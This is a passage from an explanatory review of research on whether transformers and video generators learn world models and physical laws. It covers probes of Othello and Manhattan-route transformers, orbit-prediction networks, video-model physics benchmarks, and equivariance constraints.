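On the line of five positions, both networks always chose legal moves, but the LSTM relied much more on position when it generalised. This may be because the LSTM keeps a running summary that resembles a state, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier move. All the networks did better on shorter lines. In Othello, training the transformer on 20 million games left its same-state score unchanged and lowered its different-state score.

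Vafa and colleagues proposed that these networks group together states with the same legal next moves, rather than generalising by state. Two Othello boards can have different discs but allow exactly the same moves, and a network that treats them as one board makes no mistake on the next move, though it may make one later. To test this, they split the different-state score in two. The transformer scored 0.63 on boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 on different boards with the same legal moves. All five types of network showed such a gap, both in Othello and on the line. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, many of the boards had wrong discs but allowed exactly the right moves.

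The Othello scores come from a narrow test. All the sequences were parts of 210 ten-move openings that contained the same moves in different orders. The scores also depend on the number of examples in the new task. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's different-state score rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but its same-state score fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

Training on moves also clearly helped with some new tasks. The transformer trained on moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one trained from scratch. So training on moves had taught the transformer something about the discs that later training could use. The probe shows only that it did not generalise by the full board when it had few examples, not that it had learned nothing about the board.

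### Information that a network contains but does not use

Kenneth Li and colleagues, and then Neel Nanda and colleagues, had already recovered the Othello board in 2023 from the internal numbers of transformers trained only on moves. Nanda's group used linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal numbers, with weights chosen to match a known quantity, such as the colour of the disc on one square. If a probe also matches well on new games, the internal numbers must contain that information.

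This is compatible with the results of the inductive bias probe, because a network can contain information that has little influence on what it learns next. Suppose two of a network's internal numbers are 10L and B. L is +1 or −1 depending on which moves are legal, and B is +1 or −1 depending on the colour of one disc. A linear probe can recover B perfectly by ignoring the first number. Now someone trains a new output layer on a few boards where the right answer is B, but where L happens to equal B every time. Gradient descent from zero weights then leads to the prediction

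(100L + B) / 101.

For a board with L = 1 and B = −1, this gives 0.98, but the right answer is −1. The new layer relies almost entirely on the legal moves because they produce the larger signal. A wider set of examples would correct this, but the inductive bias probe deliberately provides few. This is only one way both results could be true, and Vafa and colleagues did not test it.

A quantity can even be readable without affecting the task that the network already performs. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports an example from arithmetic, in which a transformer learned to extract one digit of a number N written in base B:

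y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B.

For the number 345 in base 10 with D = 1, this means dividing by 10, dropping the fraction to get 34, and keeping the last digit, 4. The network contained numbers resembling the quotient N/B^D, but interventions on its internal numbers showed that the answer depended on earlier information about D, not on these quotients.

To show that a network uses a quantity, researchers must therefore change the quantity inside the network and check whether the output changes accordingly. Such tests sometimes confirm the obvious interpretation. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, researchers used two correlational and two causal criteria to study a transformer trained on oscillating systems, and concluded that it computes a matrix exponential, a standard way to solve the equations of such systems.

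Even a successful causal test is evidence about the network rather than its environment. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) makes this point about scientific uses of AI and cites a study of gene activity in which a network's internal circuits reflected which genes are active together rather than which genes control others. A linear probe tests only for what researchers choose to look for, so it can more easily check for a known law than discover a new one.

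### A map of Manhattan

An earlier study of taxi routes shows how much a causal test can change the interpretation of accurate predictions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and then turns such as "north" or "east". One transformer learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Both predicted legal turns nearly every time.

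However, legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrated this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested whether each transformer allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. A true map would score 1. The transformer trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. They also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk transformer's routes, and found streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they forced detours by replacing 1% of turns with the legal turn to which the transformer assigned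 the lowest probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% for the transformer trained on shortest routes. For the one trained on random walks, about half the routes were still valid when they replaced 75% of turns. They concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the street map.

By contrast, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, concluded that the random-walk transformer contained a map and used it. From the transformer's internal numbers, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then replaced the internal pattern for the current intersection with the pattern for another one. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the transformer's next turn was right for the substituted intersection, compared with 8% when they inserted the patterns of random intersections.

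Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to overlap between the network's patterns for thousands of intersections, which it packs into a small part of its internal space. When a long route is still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for another can override it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When they strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of legal routes rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

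This also casts doubt on the test that compares two routes to the same intersection. The network represented the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed the test. Beckmann and colleagues attribute these failures to the difficulty of the long routes that the test creates. But strengthening the signal raised the score only from 0.52 to 0.69, so this explanation may be incomplete.

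Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. This agrees with the grouping of Othello boards, but here the network could still distinguish the intersections. The grouping helped, because a network that confuses two such intersections still makes a legal turn.

Their result does not hold for all the taxi models. In the transformer trained on shortest routes, they could reliably identify only 13% of intersections. The training data made the largest difference, probably because random walks visit streets that shortest routes avoid. The 2024 study had found the same in Othello, where a transformer trained on synthetic games did well on the study's tests and one trained on championship games did badly.

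### What tokens did to the space of the orbits

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first attributed the orbit transformer's failure to its tokens. Each bin's token is only a label, which the network represents as a list of numbers. These numbers are random at the start of training, so neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as distant ones. The network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501.

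Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to try to read each bin's position from its list of numbers in the transformer that Vafa's group had released. The probe reached an R² of about 0.86. The recovered positions were roughly in order from left to right, but the fine structure was badly distorted, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clumps. Liu and colleagues argued that no network could use such a map to calculate a force that depends on distance.

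In smaller experiments with one-dimensional waves, they measured how this distortion depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With very large amounts of data, the improvement slowed.

The poor map is plausibly part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. The probe tested only for a linear map in the lists of numbers that enter the network, and later layers could partly correct the distortion. They must have done so to some extent, because the transformer predicted positions extremely well.

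An alternative is to give the network the coordinates themselves and train it by regression, so that it outputs a position instead of choosing a bin. Vafa's group found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues found the same with ordinary training, because small errors built up during a rollout until the planet fell into its star or flew away. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the best amount of noise, regression beat tokens at every training set size.

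### Two past positions or a hundred

The improved network still did not represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues then changed how many past positions it could use. As with the thrown ball, two positions a short time apart are enough to predict the next one. If the time step is Δt, then approximately

next position = 2r − r_prev − (Δt)² GM r / ‖r‖³,

where r is the planet's current position relative to the star, r_prev is the one before, and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. For example, take a circular orbit with radius 1, GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. If the planet is at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which brings it back onto the circle at (0.980, 0.199).

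With only two positions, a network has to compute something equivalent to this last term. With a hundred, it can instead fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it. Linear probes gave results that fit this distinction:

| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the parameters of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The parameters of the ellipse included its length and width. Between two and a hundred positions, the results changed gradually from one pattern to the other. Liu and colleagues call the network with two positions Newtonian and the one with a hundred Keplerian.

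The Keplerian network predicted better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its robustness to noise. An error in one of a hundred positions hardly changes the fitted ellipse, while an error in one of two positions directly changes the estimated velocity. So anyone who chose between these networks by their accuracy on familiar orbits would have rejected the one that represented the force better. *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu's post about the paper, defends the Keplerian approach for everyday prediction. People can tell where a thrown ball will land without Newton's equations, probably by continuing its arc.

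The label "Newtonian" is stronger than the probe results justify. Liu and colleagues set GM to 1 in every simulation, so the force they looked for was 1/r² toward the star and depended only on the planet's position. The network therefore could not have learned to separate the effect of mass from the effect of distance. They also reported the best R² among all layers and did not change the force inside the network to see whether the predicted orbit changed. An R² of 0.9 is also not negligible, so each network contained a fair amount of information about both descriptions.

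Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism will also predict well far from its training data, where a curve-fitter can't, but they present no experiment on this. In their training data, the planet's distance from the star was between 0.1 and 3.6. A network can match 1/r² very closely over that range and still differ completely from it at a distance of 10, like the networks that matched a parabola only up to x = 3. Limiting the network to two past positions restricts what the next position can depend on, but not how the force varies with distance beyond the data. A network with Newton's laws built in could not depart from 1/r² in this way.

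### Tests that would separate Kepler from Newton

The two descriptions make the same predictions for a planet that orbits a single star undisturbed, so a useful test has to change something. Changing only the star's mass would put the Newtonian network at a disadvantage. Suppose the star is twice as heavy, and a planet again follows a circle of radius 1, now at a higher speed. The next position requires a gravitational correction of 0.08, but the network has learned 0.04. As with the ball on the Moon, the difference can be detected from three positions but not from two. A hundred positions would also show how quickly the planet moves along its ellipse, so the Keplerian network might well predict the orbit better. A fair comparison would train both networks on stars of different masses, with the mass or at least a third position as an input. Researchers could then test them on a mass outside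 the training range.

A third body is a better test of whether a network has something like Newton's law. If a second star with mass M₂ is at position r₂, it adds another term to the planet's acceleration:

acceleration = −GM r / ‖r‖³ − GM₂ (r − r₂) / ‖r − r₂‖³.

The planet's path is then no longer an ellipse, so Kepler's rule fails, but Newton's law still applies if the same calculation is repeated for the second star. Neither network has an input for a second star, so someone would first have to build a network that accepts several bodies and train it on systems where only one of them attracts the planet noticeably.

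Another test would need no new inputs. Halfway through a simulation, the experimenter suddenly increases the planet's speed by 10%. A planet on the circle of radius 1 would then move onto a moderately stretched ellipse, of a kind that was common in the training data. After two more positions, the network with two inputs has enough information to follow the new orbit. The network with a hundred inputs still has mostly positions from the old orbit. If it fits a single ellipse to all of them, its predictions should be wrong until the old positions drop out. If it recovers at once, it is doing something other than fitting one ellipse.

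Models that look equally good on familiar data can perform differently after a simple change, such as rotating the system. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) compares two small modules added to a transformer that forecasts planetary motion. One uses only quantities that stay the same when the whole system is rotated, and the other has no such restriction. On ordinary forecasts, the restricted module did better in two of five training runs. On systems rotated through twelve angles, it did better in four of five, and its average error was less than half the other module's (0.113 against 0.241), though five runs is a small sample.

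## Do video models learn physical laws or imitate similar examples?

Unlike the transformers that predicted orbits, which received the planets' positions, a video model receives only pixels, so it also has to infer where objects are and how fast they move. If a generated ball moves at the wrong speed, the model may have learned the wrong law, or it may have applied the right law to a wrong estimate of the ball's initial position or speed. Two studies seem to disagree about whether video models learn physical laws, partly because only one of them could distinguish between these two errors.

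### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Kang and colleagues trained diffusion models, which generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The training videos simulated a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a thrown ball falling. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. The network that compressed the frames had already been trained on other videos, but the part that predicted motion started from random weights.

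To measure the error, the researchers tracked the balls in the generated clips and averaged the absolute difference between the generated and correct velocities. Even correct clips had an error of 0.010, because the tracking was slightly inexact. For a ball at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters and 3 million training videos had an error of 0.012 inside the training range and 0.427 outside it. More data did not close the gap. For a model with 90 million parameters, the error outside the range was 0.433 after 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

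The law in this test is very simple, since the ball moves at constant speed. A ReLU network given the speed as a number could extrapolate this linear relation well beyond its training data. The video models had to infer the speed from compressed frames and then draw a ball moving at that speed, and the error does not show which of these steps failed.

### Signs of copying

Kang and colleagues then left gaps in the training data. One training set contained only speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0. When the first frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down until its motion resembled the training videos. With a narrower gap, most predictions were right. Adding some of the missing speeds also helped, even though the total number of videos stayed the same.

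For collisions, the training data left out square regions of the plane formed by the two balls' initial speeds. Errors stayed small in a missing square surrounded by training data and became large beyond the outer edge of the data. The convex hull of the training data was informative here because its coordinates were the speeds that determine the outcome, not thousands of pixels. But the wide gap between 1.25 and 3.75 also lies inside the hull, so being inside it was not enough to keep errors small.

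The most striking evidence of imitation comes from another experiment, with training speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and test speeds from 1.0 to 2.5. A model trained only on balls moving right made the slow balls move too fast. A second model also trained on mirror images of the same videos, with balls moving left, and it sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction right after the given frames. Kang and colleagues suggest that the mirrored videos were the closest match. They can't have been closest in velocity, though, because a ball moving right at 1.0 differs by 1.5 from the slowest rightward example and by 3.5 from the slowest leftward one. Either the model compared videos by something other than velocity, or it had only a weak signal of the direction and filled in the rest from the general mix of training videos, which would be a different failure from copying one example.

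To find out which similarities to the training videos matter most, they trained models on pairings such as red balls and blue squares, then tested them with the pairings swapped. In all 1,400 test cases, the model kept the object's colour and changed its shape within a few frames, so a red square became a ball and a blue ball became a square. When the training videos showed small red balls and large blue ones, the model kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 test cases. Comparing the features two at a time gave the ranking colour, size, velocity, shape. When two features conflict, the object keeps the higher-ranked one, and the other changes to match the training videos.

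The training videos did not rule out a square turning into a ball. They were equally consistent with the rule that objects keep their shape and the rule that red objects are balls. The two rules give different predictions only for red squares, just as "green" and "grue" differ only for emeralds not yet examined. The order of features therefore describes these models' inductive bias, and it may be different for models trained on videos that include red objects of many shapes.

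Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, tested imitation of the nearest example more directly, on three publicly available generators that they did not retrain. They requested a series of values for a physical quantity, such as the strength of gravity, and calculated from the generated motion which value the video actually showed. If a model can imitate only values up to θ_edge, the largest common one, a request for θ should give

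shown value = min(θ, θ_edge).

If θ_edge is 15 m/s², requests for 20 m/s² and 25 m/s² should both give 15 m/s². A model with a single default value, perhaps Earth's gravity, would instead drift towards that default whatever the request.

Neither pattern fitted the results. In two of the three generators, the videos showed one of a few wrong values, and the random seed, which sets the starting noise, determined which one. For example, CogVideoX produced nearly the same gravity for every request with a given seed, and a different gravity with another seed. Averaging over seeds would hide this. However, the requests to CogVideoX were text prompts that named, for example, the Moon or Jupiter, so the model may have failed to connect the words with the motion. The test scenes were also very plain drawings, unlike ordinary video.

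### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues got much better results when the test scenes showed familiar types of object in new combinations. They used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other object types, which allowed 70 combinations. They held out ten of these for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically plausible.

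| Model size | Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The number of combinations rose along with the number of videos, so the fall from 67% to 10% doesn't show that more data of the same kind would help. Kang and colleagues attribute the fall to wider coverage and model size. Even the six-combination set showed every pair of object types together, but the models still needed to see many larger groups.

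The successes also show that video models can do more than copy whole training videos. In one experiment, half the training videos showed two balls colliding away from any wall, and the other half showed a ball bouncing off a wall. When two balls then collided near a wall, the model correctly generated the collision and then the bounce. No training video contained that sequence, so the model must have combined parts of several. A model that recombines short events in this way can handle many different scenes and still fail when a ball moves faster than any in its training videos.

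### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, started from six large video generators that other groups had trained. They added small modules and trained these on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training objective compared the generated video with the simulated one and included no physics loss, a penalty for violating a known equation. Before this training, none of the six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

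Each model received a picture of the lamp and the sideways motion of the ceiling, and generated 12 seconds of video in pieces of 2 seconds. After the first piece, the last 2 seconds of its own output became part of its input, which makes this a rollout. The lamp's angle θ follows

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ, with ω² = g/L.

Here u is the ceiling's position, L is the length of a simple pendulum with the same natural period as the lamp, ζ is a small damping constant, g is gravitational acceleration, and each prime marks a rate of change. Li and colleagues tested three consequences, or "tiers", of this law, each harder to detect in the training videos than the one before.

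The first tier is resonance. For small angles, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so the equation becomes linear. The lamp then follows the ceiling when the ceiling moves slowly, swings widely when the shaking matches its natural frequency, and barely moves when the shaking is much faster. All six models reproduced this pattern, and at resonance the size of their response was within 6% of the correct value.

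The arc constraint is the second tier. A rigid rod keeps the lamp on a circle, so a lamp at distance D from its pivot must rise by

z = D − √(D² − x²) ≈ x²/(2D)

when it moves sideways by x. With D = 1 metre and x = 0.3, the rise is 4.6 centimetres, or about two pixels in these videos. Five models kept the lamp close to the circle. The sixth, SANA, did not on larger swings.

The third tier is the lengthening of the period with amplitude. For large angles, sin θ is noticeably smaller than θ, so the force that returns the lamp to the middle is weaker than the linear equation implies. If T₀ is the period of very small swings, the period of a swing that starts at angle θ₀ is

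T = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + …),

with θ₀ in radians. A lamp that takes 2 seconds for a small swing takes about 2.15 seconds for a swing from 60°. This nonlinear effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos, and most of it came from the 1% of two-second pieces in which the lamp swung beyond 45°. Five models still reproduced it when they received 2 seconds of correct earlier motion.

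The models could have done so by copying the period from those 2 seconds. To check this, Li and colleagues replaced the 2 seconds with the motion of an imaginary pendulum whose period never changes, ending in the same frame. The lengthening weakened only slightly, so the models were mostly not copying the period.

### Changing the earthquake halfway

A model could also have reproduced a familiar swing from the first few seconds of shaking. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the ceiling's motion after 6 seconds in 24 unseen cases. They halved it, switched it to another motion or stopped it, which gave 63 altered versions. Up to that moment, each pair of original and altered videos had the same history. If Δx is the correct change in the lamp's position and Δx̂ the generated change, the error is

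N = RMS(Δx̂ − Δx) / RMS(Δx),

where RMS is the root-mean-square average over time. They counted a version as followed if N was below 0.5 and the two changes were positively correlated. A video that ignored the alteration would have scored above 0.74 every time.

Wan, the model with the lowest position error overall, followed 60 of the 63. Four other models followed between 53 and 63, and SANA followed 27. The test is an intervention, and its results are hard to explain as replay of whole training videos, but it still measures behaviour. Li and colleagues say a model has learned a law if its videos obey the law in unseen cases, whatever happens inside the network.

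### Law, state and propagation

Five of the six models thus reproduced the law, but most of them failed when they had to start a large swing from a single picture. A rollout needs three things to go right:

- The model must reproduce the law, which determines how a given state changes.
- It must infer the state from its input. For a pendulum, this means both a position and a velocity.
- It must propagate the state, so that each new piece of video starts with the position and velocity that the last one ended with.

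A single picture of a lamp at 60° does not show its velocity. When Li and colleagues released a lamp from rest at 60° and gave the models only the first frame, Hunyuan and Helios each left it motionless in all 40 attempts. Other models made it swing with a shrinking amplitude or the wrong period. Only Wan reproduced the longer period of larger swings, with three of four random seeds. When given 2 seconds of correct motion ending in the same pose, even Hunyuan made the lamp swing, with a longer period for larger swings.

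The models failed only on unfamiliar poses. When the release angle was 10° or 20°, every model made the lamp swing in at least 78 of 80 attempts. Every training video began with a lamp hanging at rest, so the examples would all have fit the rule that a lamp in the first frame stays still unless the ceiling moves, as Hunyuan's floating lamp does.

Li and colleagues tested error propagation by replacing a model's own last 2 seconds with the correct ones. This reduced the typical horizontal error in the video after the first 2 seconds by 61% to 76%, depending on the model. When they froze the correct history at its last frame, which preserves the pose but removes the motion, errors became about ten times as large. A delay of only two frames made five models less accurate than their own rollouts. When Wan kept fewer new frames before starting the next piece, the lamp in its video lost energy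 up to about twice as fast, although the lamp and the physical law were the same.

Separating the three also shows that an overall error can be misleading. In one version of Wan, which had also learned to simulate a double pendulum and a rocking block, removing some small modules increased the error 4.5 times but preserved all three tiers for the lamp. Most of the extra error came from swinging the lamp as if it were 10% shorter. For the rocking block, by contrast, a correct history reduced the position error by about a fifth, but the loss of speed when the block hit the floor stayed far too small. In the model's own rollouts, it was only 31% of the correct value. Li and colleagues suggest that the law of a swing applies at every moment, while an impact lasts only an instant and so contributes little to training.

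### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies differ in at least three ways that could explain their results.

| | Kang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Random weights, apart from the video compressor | Pretrained generators with small added modules |
| Input | Three frames of a moving ball | A first frame or 2 seconds of video, and the ceiling's motion throughout |
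| Unfamiliar cases | Speeds and sizes outside the training range | Large swings that were rare in training, lengths outside the training range, and new scenes |

Pretraining seems to matter most. Li and colleagues tested its effect by training two networks on the lamp videos without a pretrained generator, keeping only Wan's video compressor. On familiar kinds of cases, both networks had about half Wan's error. Both also reproduced the lengthening period when given 2 seconds of motion. The researchers then tried lamps shorter and longer than any in training. They estimated the pendulum length that best fit each generated swing, and checked whether it was below the training range for the shorter lamps and above it for the longer ones. It was in all 36 trials for Wan, but in only 14 to 18 for the networks trained from scratch. Given a scene with three lamps, those networks merged them into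 a single object in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training video.

The networks trained from scratch therefore behaved much as Kang and colleagues would predict, and they would have come out ahead in a comparison on familiar data. Wan's typical error in length was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away, so it was not simply reproducing the nearest example. The comparison is complicated by size, because the smaller copy of Wan trained from scratch had only as many parameters as the modules added to the original, making it a much smaller network overall. But larger networks did not improve Kang and colleagues' results outside the training range.

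It's also uncertain how far these lengths were from those in Wan's pretraining videos, which probably included hanging lamps, swings and pendulums of many lengths. A 1.76-metre lamp was outside the range of the lamp videos, which ended at 1.51 metres, but it may have been well within the range of the pretraining videos. If so, pretraining widened the range of lengths covered by the training data rather than teaching the model to extrapolate.

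The difference in inputs may explain less. The ceiling's motion gave Li's models a continuous cue about when the lamp should move, while Kang's models had no such cue after the third frame. But the lengthening of the period appeared in lamps that swung freely under a motionless ceiling, where the input contained no cue either. The three frames given to Kang's models determined the ball's velocity, so missing information can't explain their errors.

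These tests differ greatly in how far they go beyond the training data. The lamp videos included rare swings beyond 45°, so reproducing the longer period at 60° shows that a model can learn a weak effect from few examples, which is different from predicting a speed outside the training range. The lengths tested did require extrapolation from the lamp videos, but only about 15% beyond the training range. In the experiment with reversing balls, the slowest test speed was 60% below the slowest in training.

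The two studies' measurements are compatible with each other, but they contradict the claim that video models always imitate the nearest training example. Neither study adapted a large pretrained generator to balls within a narrow range of speeds and then tested it far outside that range, which is the experiment that would best separate the remaining explanations.

### A rare rule, shown once

Pretraining also has a drawback, because a model that has learned what usually happens may predict it even when its input shows otherwise. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called TailWorld to test this. In the two-dimensional version, a disc hits a movable pillar. Their mass ratio and the elasticity of the collision make up the "rule", which affects how they bounce but not how they move before contact.

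The model receives a demonstration video in which the rule is visible. It then receives half a second of a new scene, in which nothing has collided yet, and predicts the next 5 seconds. Because the starting positions and speeds are new, it can't succeed by replaying the demonstration. For each new scene, Xiao and colleagues computed two reference futures, one under the demonstrated rule and one under a rule that was common in training. A prediction closer to the second shows a bias towards the common rule. The rare rules always made up 5% of the training examples, and the common rules were 1, 4 or 16 times as frequent.

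Xiao and colleagues illustrate the bias with MaNGO, an earlier method that adapts to new physical conditions from example trajectories. After the collision, its predicted paths stayed closer to the common rule than to the rule in the examples. The plotted paths show the direction of the bias but not its average size, and MaNGO predicts positions, not video. They also tested two video generators, Cosmos and Wan, but didn't train them on TailWorld, so the generators' large errors can't show a bias toward rules common in TailWorld.

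The proposed correction, called RIFT, represents a rule as a short list of numbers z and predicts the next positions p from

p_next = 2p − p_prev + b(s) + A(s)z.

As in the formula for orbits, the first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The network learns b and A, which depend on the current situation s, while z stays the same for the whole video. RIFT keeps a list of rules from training and adjusts each one to the demonstration. It then selects the rule with the lowest value of

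E − τ log n,

where E measures how poorly the adjusted rule explains the demonstration and how much adjustment it needed, and n is the number of training examples with that rule. The user chooses τ. If one rule was 16 times as common as another, the rare one wins only if its E is lower by more than τ log 16, or about 2.8τ. At τ = 0, frequency has no influence.

This is close to Bayes' theorem with training frequencies as the prior. Such a prior is reasonable when rules are as common in use as in training. If a rule was common in training only because it was easy to film, the prior is a mistake and a smaller τ is better.

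RIFT's average position error was 0.090 metres in two dimensions, compared with 0.177 for MaNGO, the next best method. In three dimensions it was 0.099, compared with 0.177 for the next best method. The reduction can't all be due to the frequency term, because RIFT also differs from the other methods in how it represents and fits rules. Removing the step that adjusts the rule to the demonstration hurt performance most. The setting of τ made less difference after a full six-second demonstration, as expected when the evidence is strong.

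### How leading generators score in 2026

Benchmarks test generators on many phenomena, usually without training them on the test scenes first. Three recent ones measure quite different things.

Physics-IQ Verified compares a generated video with a recording of the real event. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) lists scores for videos generated from a single image, including 42.7 for Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super, 39.8 for MiniMax H3 and 32.2 for the larger Wan 2.2 model. The paper also presents a method for improving these scores, which adds a separate set of internal variables to the generator, fills them with a forecast of the scene, and trains them to match the real future. This raised the smaller Cosmos 3 Nano's score from 37.3 to 43.6. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* that measuring similarity to a recording does not directly test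 a physical law. The score also depends on the quality of the recording and on how well the two videos line up.

Principia, which Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Principia*, needs no recording of the correct outcome. Each scene contains two objects whose motions must stand in a known relation. For example, two blocks of different mass on identical ramps should reach the bottom together. If F₁ and F₂ are two quantities that should be equal, the score is

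S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|).

Arrival times of 1.0 and 1.2 seconds give a score of 0.91. The scale of the picture and the frame rate cancel out, which is useful because a generated video has no reliable scale for distance or time. Real videos scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on the eight phenomena. The best generator, Wan 2.2 with 14 billion parameters, averaged 0.419, just ahead of Google's Omni at 0.409 and Veo 3.1 at 0.379. All six generators scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality.

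Much of the shortfall in the 0.42 average probably comes from videos that scored zero because an object did not move in even roughly the right direction. The average therefore does not mean that the typical video was moderately wrong. To score 0.42 on arrival times, one block would have to take nearly four times as long as the other. Results varied widely by phenomenon. Omni reached 0.852 on the sliding blocks, but no generator exceeded 0.08 on the momentum test, in which rolling balls hit wooden blocks.

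*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* covers more than mechanics. Its 40 tasks include reflection, melting ice, magnetism and surface tension, and most of them also test relations that need no calibration. A ball thrown at 45° should rise to a quarter of the distance it travels, for example, whatever its speed. The total score is

0.15C + 0.85P.

C is another AI model's rating of whether the objects stay consistent and visible, and P measures agreement with the physical relation. Both are out of 100, and P counts as zero if C is below 80. The best of eight generators scored 57.76. Since C can contribute at most 15 points, that generator must have averaged at least 50 on P. Its score is not directly comparable with the 0.419 on Principia, because the tasks, generators and treatment of failed videos differ.

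None of these totals shows whether a generator lacks the physical law or has inferred the wrong state. In Principia's pendulum test, a generator receives a single picture of two weights already pulled to one side, similar to the condition in which Hunyuan's lamp never moved. Thozhiyoor and colleagues describe videos from Wan in which both weights swing to the centre and then hover. Li's adapted version of Wan made a lamp swing with the right period, so a poor score on this test doesn't necessarily mean that a generator can't learn the law.

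Physics-IQ Verified allows a partial check because it also has a version in which the generator continues a short video instead of a single image. This version should be easier if state inference is a large part of the problem. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports that switching from image to video input raised the score of Cosmos 3 Nano from 37.3 to 46.5 and that of Cosmos 3 Super from 42.7 to 48.0, but lowered that of MiniMax H3 from 39.8 to 37.7.

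## What do built-in physical and structural constraints achieve?

Kang and colleagues' video models could turn a red square into a ball because nothing in their design required objects to keep their shape. An engineer who knows such a rule can build it in as a structural constraint, which restricts the functions a model can represent. The model then follows the rule even in cases unlike its training data. But each constraint covers only some unseen cases, and where the rule is false, more data can't correct the model.

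### Symmetry

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves a law unchanged, such as rotating a whole solar system. A model f is equivariant to a set of transformations if

f(gx) = g f(x)

for every transformation g in the set and every input x. Rotating the input and then predicting must give the same result as predicting first and then rotating the prediction. For an output without a direction, such as an energy, the requirement is f(gx) = f(x), and the name for this is invariance.

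Suppose x is a planet's position relative to its star and f gives its acceleration. The model has learned that a planet at (1, 0) has acceleration (−1, 0), towards the star. A quarter turn moves the planet to (0, 1). An equivariant model must turn the acceleration too, so it predicts (0, −1) even if no training example had a planet at (0, 1). This acceleration also points towards the star.

In three dimensions we can work out exactly what the constraint leaves open. Let r be the planet's position. Rotating space about the line through the star and the planet leaves r unchanged, so it must leave f(r) unchanged too, and only vectors along that line have this property. Any two positions at the same distance are also related by a rotation. Therefore

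f(r) = φ(‖r‖) r,

where φ is some function of distance alone. Data from one direction determine the prediction in every direction, but nothing restricts φ beyond the distances in the data. A designer could cover new distances by also requiring f(λr) = λ⁻² f(r) for every positive λ, but that would supply the inverse-square law itself.

Engineers can enforce equivariance by restricting every layer to operations that respect it, or by averaging. For a finite set G of rotations that includes their combinations and inverses, the average

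(1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ f(gx)

is equivariant whatever f is, at the cost of running f once for each rotation. A cheaper alternative is data augmentation, in which an ordinary network trains on randomly rotated copies of the examples. This makes the network only approximately equivariant, though often very nearly so. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained an ordinary transformer in this way to predict molecular energies and the forces on atoms. When they rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it to an average cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8°.

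Equivariance does harm when the environment lacks the symmetry. For example, suppose a model of falling balls is equivariant to all rotations and receives only the ball's velocity. At release, the velocity is zero, which no rotation changes. The predicted acceleration must also stay the same under every rotation, so it must be zero, and the model predicts that the ball will stay in the air. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem in its simulations of colliding objects by making the direction of gravity an input that rotates with the scene.

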